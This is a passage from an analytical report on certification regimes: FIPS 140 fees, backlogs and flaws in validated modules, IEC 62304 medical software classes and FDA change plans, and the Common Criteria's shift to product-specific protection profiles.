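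A vendor pays the laboratory and also pays NIST a fee for the government's review. NIST publishes its fees. A blog post by Minnoch (2014) recorded the earlier increase and urged readers to submit before the August 2014 deadline to save $2,000 or more. The table gives the fee for a new module in US dollars.

| Starting | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2014 | 2,750 | 3,750 | 5,250 | 7,250 |
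| August 2014 | 4,250 | 5,750 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| October 2016 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 | 15,000 |
| October 2018 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| January 2024 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 15,500 | 17,000 |
| January 2025 | 16,000 | 17,000 | 17,500 | 19,000 |

The 2025 fees still applied in 2026. The Level 1 fee was already $2,750 in a notice that NIST updated from 2003 to 2007, so it hardly changed for about a decade and then rose almost sixfold. The gap between levels also shrank. A Level 4 review cost more than two and a half times as much as a Level 1 review before August 2014, but about a fifth more in 2026.

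The laboratory's fee is harder to find. NIST's *Information on CST Lab Accreditation and Fees* (2016) refers vendors to the laboratories for prices, and Lawlor says only that the fees can be significant. He estimates that testing a typical Level 1 module takes two to four months, which suggests the laboratory charges well over $16,000. Vendors also pay their own engineers to write the documents and answer the questions.

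NIST can charge an extra $1,000 to $4,000 when a report takes longer to review because it is complex or of poor quality. An older NIST notice described this simply as a charge for deficient reports, with faults ranging from missing documents to security problems. The charge gives laboratories a small reason to be careful. The CMVP's review of each report is the more important safeguard, and no government body did such a review for the Ingenico payment terminal.

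### A certificate for one build

If a vendor changes code inside the boundary, the FIPS certificate doesn't cover the new version until the CMVP has accepted another submission. The vendor can change everything outside the boundary as often as it likes, which is another advantage of a small module. An online shop could release a new version of its website every day and keep the same validated library for years.

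Certifying a change to a module costs less than certifying a new one. In 2026 the review fee was $5,500 for an update and $2,500 for a fix to a publicly catalogued security flaw, while a few minor changes were free. These fees are modest for one release, but a vendor that changed its module every month and filed an update each time would pay $66,000 a year in government fees, plus the laboratory's charges. NIST's early fee schedule for FIPS 140-3, from 2020, had no basic charge for security fixes.

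OpenSSL's record shows how far the certified version can lag behind the current one. Besides the certificate for version 3.1.2, the project held two under FIPS 140-2, both for versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9. OpenSSL released version 3.5 in April 2025, with new algorithms designed to resist attack by quantum computers. The certificate for that series arrived in November 2026, about 19 months later. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) reports that it covers version 3.5.9, not the 3.5.4 that the developers first submitted.

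Those 19 months harmed security. Hurst notes that web browsers were already using the new algorithms to agree on keys, but a regulated organisation could not count them as validated cryptography. By December 2026, only 23 of the 854 FIPS 140-3 records he examined covered either of the two main new algorithms. Six of the eight software certificates for the new signature method had been issued in November.

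Even then, many customers had to wait for the companies that made their software. If the maker of a hospital's records system has built OpenSSL into its program, updating the copy on the hospital's server doesn't change the one inside the program, so the hospital needs a new release from the maker. The certificate also names the operating environments in which the laboratory tested the module. Running it elsewhere puts the customer outside the tested configuration, though the rules let vendors or users vouch for some additional environments themselves.

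Certifying a single version conflicts most sharply with security when that version needs a security fix. In November 2007 the OpenSSL project disclosed that version 1.1.1 of its validated module produced random numbers that were much too predictable. A programming error in the mandatory self-test had stopped the generator from collecting fresh random data. The project corrected the error in version 1.1.2, but the certificate covered only version 1.1.1, so the new version needed its own approval. In the meantime, a government user could keep the validated module with its known flaw or install the repaired one, which was clearly safer but officially counted as giving no protection because it was unvalidated.

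The special route for security fixes shortens this period but doesn't remove it. A vendor can repair flaws outside the boundary immediately. But a customer can't always have the latest patch and an unbroken record of compliance at the same time. Replacing the AI model inside a certified agent would raise the same problem.

Certificates can also lose their value even though the product hasn't changed. At the end of 2017, NIST stopped accepting some older ways of encrypting one key with another. The CMVP moved affected modules to its historical list, and agencies may use modules on that list only for existing systems. Some vendors could keep their modules off the list by correcting only the documents. The official guidance also keeps changing, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* records another revision on 20 November 2026.

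Some buyers seem to want the certificate more than the configuration it covers. According to the 808bits article, a sales engineer at a major maker of hardware security modules, the devices that guard an organisation's most important keys, said that over 90% of customers who bought validated models ran them with FIPS mode off. The figure deserves little weight because it is one sales engineer's remark, reported in an anonymous blog. The behaviour is believable, though, since a purchasing rule may require a certificate number without anyone checking the settings later.

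### Flaws in validated products

In January 2010 the German security company SySS showed that it could unlock encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim without knowing the password. The drives had Level 2 validations and used AES correctly. The weakness was in the program on the owner's computer, which checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive an unlocking message. That message was always the same, so SySS wrote a small tool that sent it regardless of what the user had typed.

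NIST's first assessment was that the fault lay in the software that authorised decryption, not in the module it had validated. On that reading, the password program was outside the module's boundary, so the tested requirements did not cover the flaw. This describes the certificate fairly but does little to defend the scheme, because Level 2 requires the module to check that an operator is entitled to act, and these drives accepted a fixed message as proof. A buyer of a "Level 2 validated" drive would surely have assumed that the laboratory's tests covered the password.

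The second case involved a flaw within the boundary. In October 2017 Shaanan Cohney, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger published an attack called DUHK, short for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". It exploited a random number generator that was on the approved list until January 2016. At each step the generator used a secret key to scramble the current time and its own internal state. Twelve of the products they identified had a fixed key in the code, so anyone who extracted the key from one copy of a product knew it for every copy.

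An attacker with the key could observe some of the generator's output in a connection, guess when the device had produced it and check the guess. A correct guess revealed the generator's internal state, from which the attacker could work out the output that the device would use for its secret keys. The researchers demonstrated the attack on older FortiGate devices, which companies use for private network connections, and could read the traffic without interfering with it.

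A known-answer test could not have caught this, because the tester supplies the key and starting state, and the module returns the right output whether or not the vendor later ships every unit with the same key. Cryptographers had known since at least 1998 that the key had to stay secret, but the standard did not properly specify how vendors should generate it. This left a gap in the requirements for a part of the module that the laboratory had tested. The researchers found the twelve products by reading public certification documents in which the vendors had disclosed the fixed keys. Reviewers had presumably read the same documents and approved the products.

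The YubiKey fault of 2019 came from the certification work. A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. Its maker, Yubico, sold a FIPS series with extra self-tests that ran when the device was powered on. Data from those tests stayed in the memory that held random numbers, and the first operations afterwards used some of it. For one common type of digital signature, this made up to 80 bits predictable in a 256-bit number that must be secret and random. Someone who collected several such signatures might have been able to work out the private key.

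The random number generator was inside the boundary and covered by the standard, so this is the clearest of the three cases in which validation missed a flaw in something it was meant to check. The known-answer tests passed because the algorithms were correct. Finding the mistake required examining how the self-test and the generator shared memory. Ordinary YubiKeys didn't have the problem, so for a time the certified model was weaker than the ordinary one. OpenSSL had made a very similar error twelve years earlier.

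Yubico found the fault in March 2019 and obtained a certificate for the corrected firmware at the end of April. It told the public in June and offered replacements, since owners can't update the firmware on a YubiKey. So re-evaluation can be quick when the change is small and the vendor is ready, but owners of the faulty keys still went about three months without a warning.

The 808bits article lists other flaws in validated modules, including ROCA, which also affected chips with Common Criteria certificates. It also mentions Dual_EC_DRBG, an approved random number generator that many cryptographers believe the NSA designed with a back door. Because the defect was in the requirement, a vendor could implement that algorithm perfectly and pass every test.

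### How the queue grew

After the laboratory submits its report, the module joins the CMVP's list of modules in process. NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the stages that follow. Once NIST receives its fee, staff check the submission for obvious problems and may return it to the laboratory. The module then waits for reviewers, who study the documents and send comments. Once the laboratory and the reviewers have resolved the comments, the module receives a certificate number after a final check.

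The move to FIPS 140-3 slowed validation badly. The CMVP accepted the first submissions under the new edition in September 2020, but the first certificates, four for Apple modules, didn't appear until December 2022, according to atsec (2023), the laboratory that had tested them. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, a 2024 page by the consultancy Corsec, reported only 19 completed FIPS 140-3 validations. It also cited a monitoring project's figures for waiting times, which rose from 647 days in October 2023 to 728 days in May 2024.

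In June 2024 the CMVP began issuing interim certificates for modules that an accredited laboratory had fully tested and submitted before 1 January 2024. According to the notice reproduced by HCAI, California's health information department, the laboratory had to complete and sign a checklist. CMVP staff then reviewed the submission for completeness instead of examining it in the usual depth. Interim certificates lasted two years instead of five.

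The interim programme openly gave up some checking to move faster. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* called the result "reduced assurance". The four FIPS levels don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the evidence, so the certificate had to show the difference through a shorter life and a warning. NIST's *Caveats* kept interim modules on the same active list as the others, so a buyer who checked only whether a module was active would have missed the distinction.

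NIST says that interim validation greatly increased the rate of processing, but Lawlor said in October 2025 that it hadn't significantly reduced waiting times. He was a little harsh, since he estimated the queue at 13 to 15 months, well below the two years of May 2024. But a vendor facing another year of waiting after three months of testing would probably have agreed with him. Lawlor thought about 15 people were running the programme, which had 236 modules in process on 24 September 2025.

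An Amazon security component was on the list for at least 377 days from May 2025, according to *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, a record from sec-certs, a project that archives official certification data. For 329 of those days, it was waiting for a review to start. The CMVP's review then took 25 days, so halving the review time would have saved less than two weeks. The two sides needed another 23 days to settle the comments.

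### Working out the wait in 2026

Lawlor reported that the CMVP planned to shorten the queue to six months by the end of 2025 and eliminate it by the middle of 2026, using quicker, focused reviews for some modules, such as Level 1 software. The CMVP missed the second target. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 295 modules in process on 28 June 2026, more than in the previous September. The number then fell to 217 on 10 August and 201 on 8 September. NIST's own list had 183 on 23 November.

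These counts give a rough waiting time. In a fairly stable queue, the average wait in months equals the number of modules in the queue divided by the number that leave each month. The CMVP numbers its certificates in order, so the dates of two certificates give an approximate monthly rate. In sec-certs' records, certificate 5294 is dated 1 June and certificate 5445 is dated 28 July. NIST lists certificate 5581 as ending on 12 November 2031, which implies that the five-year certificate began on 12 November 2026.

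| Period in 2026 | Certificates issued | Rate per month | Modules in process | Implied wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June to 28 July | 151 | about 80 | 295 on 28 June | 3.7 months |
| 28 July to 12 November | 136 | about 39 | 183 on 23 November | 4.7 months |

The second estimate is the better guide to late 2026, but it is probably too low. Some certificates are rebrands, in which a second company puts its own name on a module the CMVP has already validated. OpenSSL offers this for its new module. Each rebrand gets its own certificate number but needs far less review. If a third of the certificates since July were rebrands, about 26 a month went to other modules, and the implied wait would be seven months. The formula is also unreliable over short periods. Lawlor counted only seven validations in August and September 2025. With 236 modules in process, that rate would imply a wait of more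 than five years.

Individual cases fit the higher end of the range. SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and six months later the CMVP was still resolving comments on it. OpenSSL's latest module took about 13 months, but it had joined the queue in 2025, when waits were longer. A few modules have fared much worse. One storage drive from SK hynix had been waiting for a review since 8 August 2025, more than 15 months.

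Some vendors' websites are out of date. Corsec's page still shows the 728-day figure, which was right in May 2024 but would badly mislead someone planning a submission now. CIQ's *FIPS Certification Status* says the government's review typically takes at least 12 months. The Amazon component's review did take that long, but the estimate looks pessimistic for a module submitted in late 2026. Laboratory testing adds two to four months, so a new validation would take between seven and eleven months from the start of testing if the current rate holds.

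The work has also moved to later stages of the process. On 23 November, only 12 of the 174 named modules were waiting for a review to begin, while 71 were in review. Another 65 were back with their laboratories, which had to answer comments or repair a submission. Hiring more government reviewers would do little for those 65. The counts don't show how much of the improvement came from lighter reviews of simple modules. Faster certification would be of doubtful value if reviewers had stopped finding problems.

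### Retirement and automation

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates, including those for OpenSSL 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, reached the end of their active life on 21 September 2026, and the CMVP's policy was to move them to the historical list. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) explained the change to buyers. The expiry did not make the OpenSSL code any weaker. A fixed end date eventually forces vendors to meet newer requirements, but a buyer who sees only the word "historical" cannot tell a sound old module from a broken one.

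NIST hopes automation will prevent another backlog. In a draft guide, Celi and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and with faster software releases. Their project began with Level 1 software, the simplest case. Laboratories send evidence in a structured format, and a server works out which requirements apply, lists any that the laboratory hasn't addressed and generates the module's public security document. The demonstration server can issue a test certificate once the submission is complete.

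In September 2024 the server still could not accept evidence from source-code inspection or process functional test results automatically. Lawlor still described the system as a pilot in October 2025. NCCoE's *New Publication*, an announcement from the NIST centre that runs the project, invited comments on the draft guide until 1 June 2026. The software can quickly find an empty field in a laboratory's report, but it would have had more trouble with the DUHK products, because their vendors had filled in the field and disclosed the fixed key.

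## 2006 to 2026: IEC 62304 and grading software by the harm it could do

IEC 62304 is a standard for how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. It covers software inside a device, such as the program that runs an infusion pump, and software that is a medical device in its own right, such as a program that analyses scans. It isn't a security certification. It doesn't require laboratory testing of the product, which the Common Criteria require, or an official body's certification of a particular version, which the CMVP provides. The manufacturer itself assigns its software to one of the three harm classes, A, B or C.

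### Who checks the manufacturer's work

The amended standard, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), defines compliance as carrying out all the tasks that apply to the software's class. An assessor, who may be the manufacturer's own internal auditor, judges compliance by inspecting the documents. The standard doesn't cover validation, the final check that the finished device meets its users' needs, so a manufacturer has to use other standards for that.

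Regulators provide the outside check. In the European Union, much of this work is done by notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to assess devices before sale. *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction to the rules for developers, explains that makers of the lowest-risk devices declare conformity themselves, while makers of riskier ones must apply to a notified body. The EU uses its own device classes for this purpose, I to III, which don't correspond to the software classes A to C.

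A notified body assesses the device against European law and uses IEC 62304 as a benchmark. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013) states that auditors may take samples to check whether a manufacturer applies the standard, but that passing the audit doesn't prove full compliance. It adds that some laboratories sell "private" certificates of compliance, which manufacturers don't have to buy. Industry experts and a German test institute drafted the document, and some notified bodies reviewed it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recognises the amended standard, according to IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a software consultancy's guide to the planned revision.

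### From a failure to a class

The manufacturer first assumes a 100% probability that the software will fail, because it can't reliably estimate how often an undiscovered bug will cause a failure. It then traces how the failure could lead to an injury. In one of Team-NB's examples, a program flips an image while processing it, the doctor mistakes left for right, and the patient loses the wrong leg.

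Finally, the manufacturer counts the protections outside the software and asks what danger remains.

| Class | Definition since 2015 |
|---|---|
| A | The software can't contribute to a hazardous situation, or outside protections make the risk acceptable |
| B | An unacceptable risk remains after outside protections, but the possible injury isn't serious |
| C | An unacceptable risk remains after outside protections, and the possible result is serious injury or death |

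A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Software that nobody has classified counts as class C.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, pointed out in October 2025 that these definitions are odd, because a manufacturer generally can't sell a product with unacceptable risks. They make more sense if "remaining risk" means the risk before the manufacturer builds protections into the software itself. On that reading, the class shows how much safety depends on the software working correctly.

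The 2015 amendment changed which protections can lower the software's class. Under the 2006 rules, only hardware could lower it, and only by one step. Team-NB told manufacturers that neither training nor a doctor's review of the output could lower it. The amended definitions refer to any protection outside the software system, and a strong enough one can lower the class from C to A. The Johner Institute's examples include a second, independent software system on its own hardware, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them.

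A person's involvement can therefore lower the harm class of medical software. A program that recommends a dose to a nurse might be in a lower class than the same program connected directly to a pump. Raising an AI agent's autonomy level could likewise raise its harm class, because it removes one of the outside protections.

IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) also deleted the words "directly or indirectly" from the definition of serious injury. A question sent to Team-NB shows why manufacturers wanted this. The sender complained that auditors used "indirectly" to put most diagnostic software in class C, since they could always imagine some improbable way for a wrong reading to lead to a death. The deletion didn't exempt diagnostic software, because the amended standard still has manufacturers consider misleading information that could lead to the wrong treatment.

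The classes differ mainly in how much of the design and testing the manufacturer must document.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work, write requirements, test the whole system and control its release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain the software, track versions and resolve reported problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Define a protection against each way the software could contribute to harm | No | Yes | Yes |
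| Document the architecture, meaning the main parts and how they connect | No | Yes | Yes |
| Verify individual units and test how they work together | No | Yes | Yes |
| Document a detailed design for every unit | No | No | Yes |

The standard did not require testing of the whole system for class A until the 2015 amendment. The difference between classes B and C is small and slightly awkward. One manufacturer asked Team-NB how it could verify a class B unit against a design that it didn't have to write down. Team-NB answered that the design exists "in the minds of the developers and testers", which is sufficient for class B under the standard.

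### Lowering the class of an infusion pump

Suppose a hospital pump delivers a strong painkiller at 2 millilitres an hour, but its motor can deliver up to 100. If the software wrongly runs the motor at full speed, the patient could stop breathing, so the software is class C. The manufacturer then fits a mechanical limiter that holds the flow below 4 millilitres an hour whatever the software does. If doctors judge that a patient at that rate would suffer nausea but no serious injury, the software can drop to class B. If they judge the remaining risk acceptable, it can drop to class A.

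The limiter deals with only one kind of failure, and the software could still stop the motor. A patient on a painkiller might then have an hour of pain, but a patient who depends on a continuous drug to maintain blood pressure could die. A limit that is safe for an adult might also allow a fatal dose for a baby. A general-purpose pump would therefore probably stay in class C even with the limiter that lowered the class of a painkiller pump for adults.

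The manufacturer can also divide the software into parts. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer can justify a lower one. The pump might contain one program that controls dosing and another that compiles usage statistics. If the statistics program can't interfere with dosing, it can be class A, and the manufacturer doesn't have to document its architecture or detailed design. The pump's software as a whole remains class C because its most dangerous part determines the overall class.

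This requires evidence that the two parts are separate. The strongest evidence is that they run on different processors. Team-NB thought separate processes under one operating system were appropriate in most cases, but the manufacturer has to show that the statistics program can't alter dosing data or take processor time that the dosing program needs. The manufacturer might run the statistics program under extreme load and check that the motor still stops on time. The leftover self-test data in the YubiKey was a failure of this kind of separation.

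### When a lower class is only a way to avoid work

The limiter is sound engineering because it makes the pump safer, and the software's lower safety class follows from that. Separation can be sound for a similar reason, since a small, isolated dosing program is easier to understand and test than one that shares everything with the statistics code.

A manufacturer can also lower the class on paper without changing the pump. It might show two programs as separate on a diagram when they still share memory, or write that a nurse will check every rate without finding out whether busy nurses do. The Johner Institute says that manufacturers must check that such protections work, which usually takes usability tests when the protection depends on a person. A software component that monitors another in the same system may reduce the risk, but it can't lower the class.

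Some manufacturers would rather stay out of the system. One app developer told Team-NB that, instead of "going through all this hassle", he preferred to state that his software wasn't for diagnosis or treatment, because otherwise he couldn't compete with other developers. Team-NB warned that he might be liable if many people used the app as a medical device and its features clearly allowed this. His case shows that a developer who classifies software honestly may be competing with others who don't, though one case isn't enough to tell how common the tactic is.

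The Johner Institute thinks lowering the class is often not worth the effort. Discussions about the class can take longer than the work they would save, developers find it hard to follow different rules for different parts of a system, and skipped tests leave bugs in place. A company that sells in the United States may save little, because the FDA varies which documents a manufacturer must submit but still expects all of them to exist. The institute calls the standard the "lower limit of non-professionalism" and recommends developing software professionally enough to meet class C as a matter of course.

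It sells advice and training on the standard, so it has some financial interest in thorough compliance. Its argument about classes B and C is still convincing, since a competent team would design and test its units anyway. The argument is weaker for class A, where the exemptions cover much more work and the software may be as harmless as the purchasing office's statistics.

### The cost in staff time

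IEC 62304 doesn't require a certificate, so there is no fee per certificate. Notified bodies charge for assessing devices, but most of the cost of following the standard is the time the manufacturer's engineers spend doing the extra work and writing the documents.

A hospital in Heidelberg kept unusually detailed records of this work. Its radiotherapy centre treats cancer with beams of protons and carbon ions, and staff must check the beam after maintenance or adjustment. The hospital wrote a program that compared the machine's settings before and after a change and suggested which checks to repeat. This cut the checks from about 48 hours to a few hours at most. But if the program wrongly reported that no check was needed, every later patient could receive a harmful dose.

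*First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304* (Höss, Lampe and colleagues, 2014) reports the work needed to bring the existing program into line with the standard. The risk assessments took 87.25 person-hours, or about 11 working days. Putting 38 protective measures in place took 240 person-days, more than a year's work for one person. An external auditor verified that the measures worked, and the sample audits of the evidence took only 26.5 hours.

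Those 240 days are a poor guide to how long the paperwork alone takes. They included considerable rebuilding and testing, some of which a careful team would have done without any standard. The hospital was also learning, and it could reuse its tools and process descriptions on later projects. Comparing the time spent on protections with the time spent on audits is more useful. The sample audits took a little over three working days, so the hospital spent more than 70 times as long on the protections as on auditing the evidence for them. Under this kind of regime, most of the effort goes into the product and its records, and the outside check can be very brief.

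The team also saw a major difference in time and cost between class A and class B. This fits the task list, since class B adds several kinds of work to class A, while class C adds mainly detailed design to class B.

### Updates and third-party software

IEC 62304 gives maintenance the same importance as development, because many incidents with medical devices have involved service or maintenance, including inappropriate software updates. However small a change is, the manufacturer must record and approve it, consider its possible effects and then decide which development tasks to repeat. Team-NB applied this even to refactoring, in which programmers tidy code without changing what it does.

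But the manufacturer makes the assessment itself and doesn't have to send each new build to a laboratory. If a small bug freezes the pump's screen, the company can often fix the bug, test the fix and release it under its own procedures. OpenSSL's developers could fix their code just as quickly, but the fixed version had to wait for a certificate.

Regulators limit this freedom for significant changes. Many US devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. IntuitionLabs notes that a change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, even if it passes the manufacturer's routine tests. The manufacturer must then wait for clearance before selling the modified device.

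Most devices also contain software that the manufacturer didn't write, such as an operating system. The standard calls this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The manufacturer must specify what it needs from each component, check that the component works in the device, and track its versions and known problems. It doesn't have to produce the component's detailed design, which it may be unable to see. A company that builds an agent around another firm's AI model is in much the same position.

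The exemption left a loophole, and someone asked Team-NB what stopped a manufacturer from declaring all its software to be SOUP and doing less work. Team-NB replied that nothing really did, as long as the software met the definition. It added that the extra work on suppliers and monitoring might cancel out the work avoided, and that such a product wouldn't meet the legal requirement to follow the state of the art. Two years later, IEC narrowed the loophole by adding a note that a complete medical software system can't count as SOUP.

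### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The rules on significant changes are more burdensome for AI devices. A manufacturer may want to retrain its model every few months as it collects new data, and retraining can affect safety even if the surrounding code stays the same. In December 2022 the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make specified changes without a new submission. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024.

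The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, including the data it will use, the tests it will run and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated model finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. The manufacturer couldn't release a version under the plan if it found only 93%. If the FDA had cleared the program only for adults, the manufacturer would need a new submission to extend its use to children. It would also need one for a change that departed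 from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

This avoids some of the delay that FIPS 140 imposes, because the regulator reviews the method of changing the device rather than each result. But the plan depends on good tests. If the fixed test set contains few scans of a rare kind of stroke, a retrained model could get worse at finding it and still pass.

### Two levels instead of three

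IEC has been trying to replace the standard for years. A draft that went to a vote in October 2019 kept the safety classes. IEC's *Health software* (2021), a later version of that draft, replaced them with a "software process rigor level". It also extended the standard beyond medical devices to other health software, such as hospital record systems. Committee members couldn't agree, according to a speaker in Jama Software's webinar recap *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, and the draft was marked as withdrawn around the end of 2021.

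The current attempt also has two levels. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I would essentially replace class A, and Level II would replace classes B and C. Supporters expect quicker decisions, because manufacturers and auditors would no longer have to argue about whether a possible injury was serious. Two levels would also be more consistent with a related standard on the security of health software, and with the FDA, which has replaced its three "levels of concern" with two levels of documentation.

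The main objection is the extra work for software now in class B. Mannion (2025) told manufacturers in *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the draft effectively moved all class B software into class C, and that they would have to plan significant work on existing products. If the Johner Institute is right about professional practice, the extra work should be modest for companies that already document their designs, and would fall mostly on those that had used class B to avoid documenting them.

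Merging B and C would remove the boundary where the difference in work is smallest but keep the one between A and B, where the Heidelberg team saw the major difference in cost. Manufacturers would therefore still have a strong reason to argue for the lower level. The proposed test for Level I may make that argument harder. According to IntuitionLabs, a preliminary risk analysis would have to find that the software can't contribute to a hazardous situation at all. Taken literally, that test would keep the painkiller pump in Level II even with its limiter, although the wording may change.

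Some experts already want to restore the distinction between classes B and C. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that members of the German committee were discussing how manufacturers could in effect do this within Level II, through their own development plans. Manufacturers could then still spend less on less dangerous software, but outsiders could no longer tell the two classes apart by the official level.

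Requirements for AI have become weaker during drafting. Mannion described three pages of mandatory AI planning in the 2025 draft, but by July 2026 the AI material was in an annex that added no new mandatory requirements.

The 2025 draft received almost 1,500 comments, and in July 2026 the working group was preparing a second committee draft. Mannion had reported a publication target of August 2026, but the Johner Institute now expects the final draft no earlier than 2028 and thinks publication may slip to 2029. The second edition was still a draft according to the IntuitionLabs guide updated on 22 October 2026, so manufacturers continue to use classes A, B and C.

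## 2009 to 2026: the Common Criteria retreats from general levels

In September 2007 NIAP announced that from 1 October the US scheme would accept products that either complied with a US government protection profile or sought EAL4 or above. *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon* (Carothers, 2009) reported that the scheme would drop its "medium robustness" profiles. By early 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Changes in store for Common Criteria* (2010), seeking EAL4 or above was no longer enough, and NIAP accepted only products that claimed to meet a US profile. If no profile existed for a product type, the vendor might still get an evaluation, but only at EAL2. Black Box's *NIAP certification vs EAL certification for security testing*, a vendor's page, dates the end of EAL-based evaluations in the United States to 2013.

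### Why the US scheme gave up EAL4

One reason for the retreat was how long evaluations took. Critics cited by Route Fifty pointed to an 18-month product life cycle, while an EAL4 evaluation could take two years.

The levels also made it hard to compare products, because vendors at the same level could claim very different things. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier examined the security targets of nearly 1,900 products with valid certificates. On average, only about 14% of products conformed to any protection profile. Among databases and operating systems certified at EAL4 or slightly above, the number of security requirements varied considerably, even between products that claimed a profile.

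The United States also retreated at the top of the scale. The NSA withdrew a demanding profile for separation kernels, which are very small operating-system cores that keep the programs on a computer apart. It cited cost, complexity and the difficulty of maintaining assurance when vendors applied the profile to complex mass-market computers.

### Prescribed tests for each product type

NIAP now requires "exact conformance", meaning that the security target must match the profile's requirements exactly. A firewall maker, for example, can't add or drop a requirement and may choose only among options that the profile offers. Common Criteria's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited, sets out the rules and confirms that other member countries recognise the resulting certificates. Agencies and companies can join the groups that write and update the profiles, according to NIAP's *Evaluating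 Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023).

Each profile comes with tests that the laboratory must run. Patel (2026) describes them in *SoK* from experience at a US laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Suppose a router's security target lists twelve cipher suites, which are combinations of encryption methods that two computers can agree to use. The evaluator offers them one at a time and finds that the router accepts only nine. In another test, the evaluator presents a deliberately broken chain of digital certificates and checks that the router rejects it for the right reason. The evaluator also restarts the device to see whether certain settings survive.

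Two laboratories should get the same results from such tests. The ND iTC, the group that writes the international profile for network devices, says one purpose of its prescribed activities is to make evaluations "comparable, transparent and repeatable". The tests also address the old complaint that evaluators only read paperwork, at least for functions that the profile covers.

They don't go very deep, though. Patel notes that evaluators test requirements one by one, so they can miss a fault that appears only when two functions interact. A device may also be easy to test when it receives a connection but hard to test when it has to start one, and the certificate doesn't show which tests were less thorough. Evaluators search public sources for possible vulnerabilities and try to exploit what they find, but only as an attacker with "basic" ability could. Patel doesn't say how often any of this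 matters, and this part of the work was the furthest from Patel's own experience.

Corsec's *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles* calls the new approach different but not less secure. That seems fair for a router's encryption settings, because the prescribed tests check them more directly than reading design documents would. It is less convincing for flaws nobody has described yet, because an EAL4 evaluator under the old approach at least had to study the design and some of the code.

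*US NIAP Overview* (Rolf, 2025) reports that NIAP had 52 profiles by March 2025 and completed 81 evaluations in the 2024 fiscal year. Network devices made up 48% of those evaluations. Someone has to write and maintain a profile for each type of product, so the US scheme works best for established types with many similar competitors. The maker of a new type of product may have to wait for a profile.

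### What countries accept from one another since 2014

The US change conflicted with the 1998 arrangement, under which members accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4. American laboratories were evaluating products against detailed profiles, while foreign ones still issued EAL4 certificates for claims written by the vendor. Route Fifty described the US policy as a step back from mutual recognition. Vendors feared a patchwork of national requirements, which Cisco's *CC Embrace Reform Extend* warned would create substantial cost and uncertainty.

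The members agreed on a compromise in 2014. They accept a foreign certificate in full if the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile, which vendors, laboratories and governments from several countries write together. Such a profile can require evidence up to EAL4. For any other certificate, they only have to accept the evidence up to EAL2, plus the vendor's procedures for fixing reported flaws. A firewall with a German EAL4 certificate and no collaborative profile therefore still has EAL4 in Germany, but a Canadian buyer may treat it as EAL2.

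The limit makes sense because more depends on the evaluator's judgement as the level rises. At EAL4 the evaluator has to decide which code to read and which attacks to try, and the laboratory's full report remains confidential, so a government abroad can't easily tell whether the work was careful. It can have more confidence in a result from a test that it helped to write. Keyfactor's *Common Criteria Evaluation* gives another reason for the collaborative profiles: software could already be out of date when its EAL certificate arrived.

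The compromise reduced what members had promised to accept from one another, but it didn't drive them away. The arrangement covered 33 countries by 2025.

### Europe keeps its high levels for smart cards

European governments had good reasons to keep the upper levels for smart cards, if not for other products. The chip in a bank card or passport is small, its design changes slowly, and a thief can spend as long as he likes attacking it in a laboratory. Under a 2010 agreement, participating European countries accepted one another's certificates up to EAL4 for ordinary products. They accepted higher levels for smart cards and for certain hardware with protective casings, if the issuing country had qualified for that work.

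Smart cards now account for most of the high-level certificates. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that about half of all certificates active in November 2023 were at EAL4 or above, and that 72% of those were for smart cards.

European evaluators rate each attack on a smart card by adding up points for the time it takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, the number of cards it uses and how much the attacker must know about the design. An attack that takes experts months with a laser gets many more points than one a student could carry out in a day with cheap tools. A card fails the highest grade of attack resistance if the laboratory finds a successful attack worth fewer than 31 points. Scoring still involves judgement, but the laboratories and national agencies share a list of known attacks and meet to keep it current.

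Europe and the United States both concluded that a general level wasn't enough. The United States fixed the tests for each product type. Europe kept open-ended attack testing but restricted the highest levels mainly to product types that a small group of specialists knew well.

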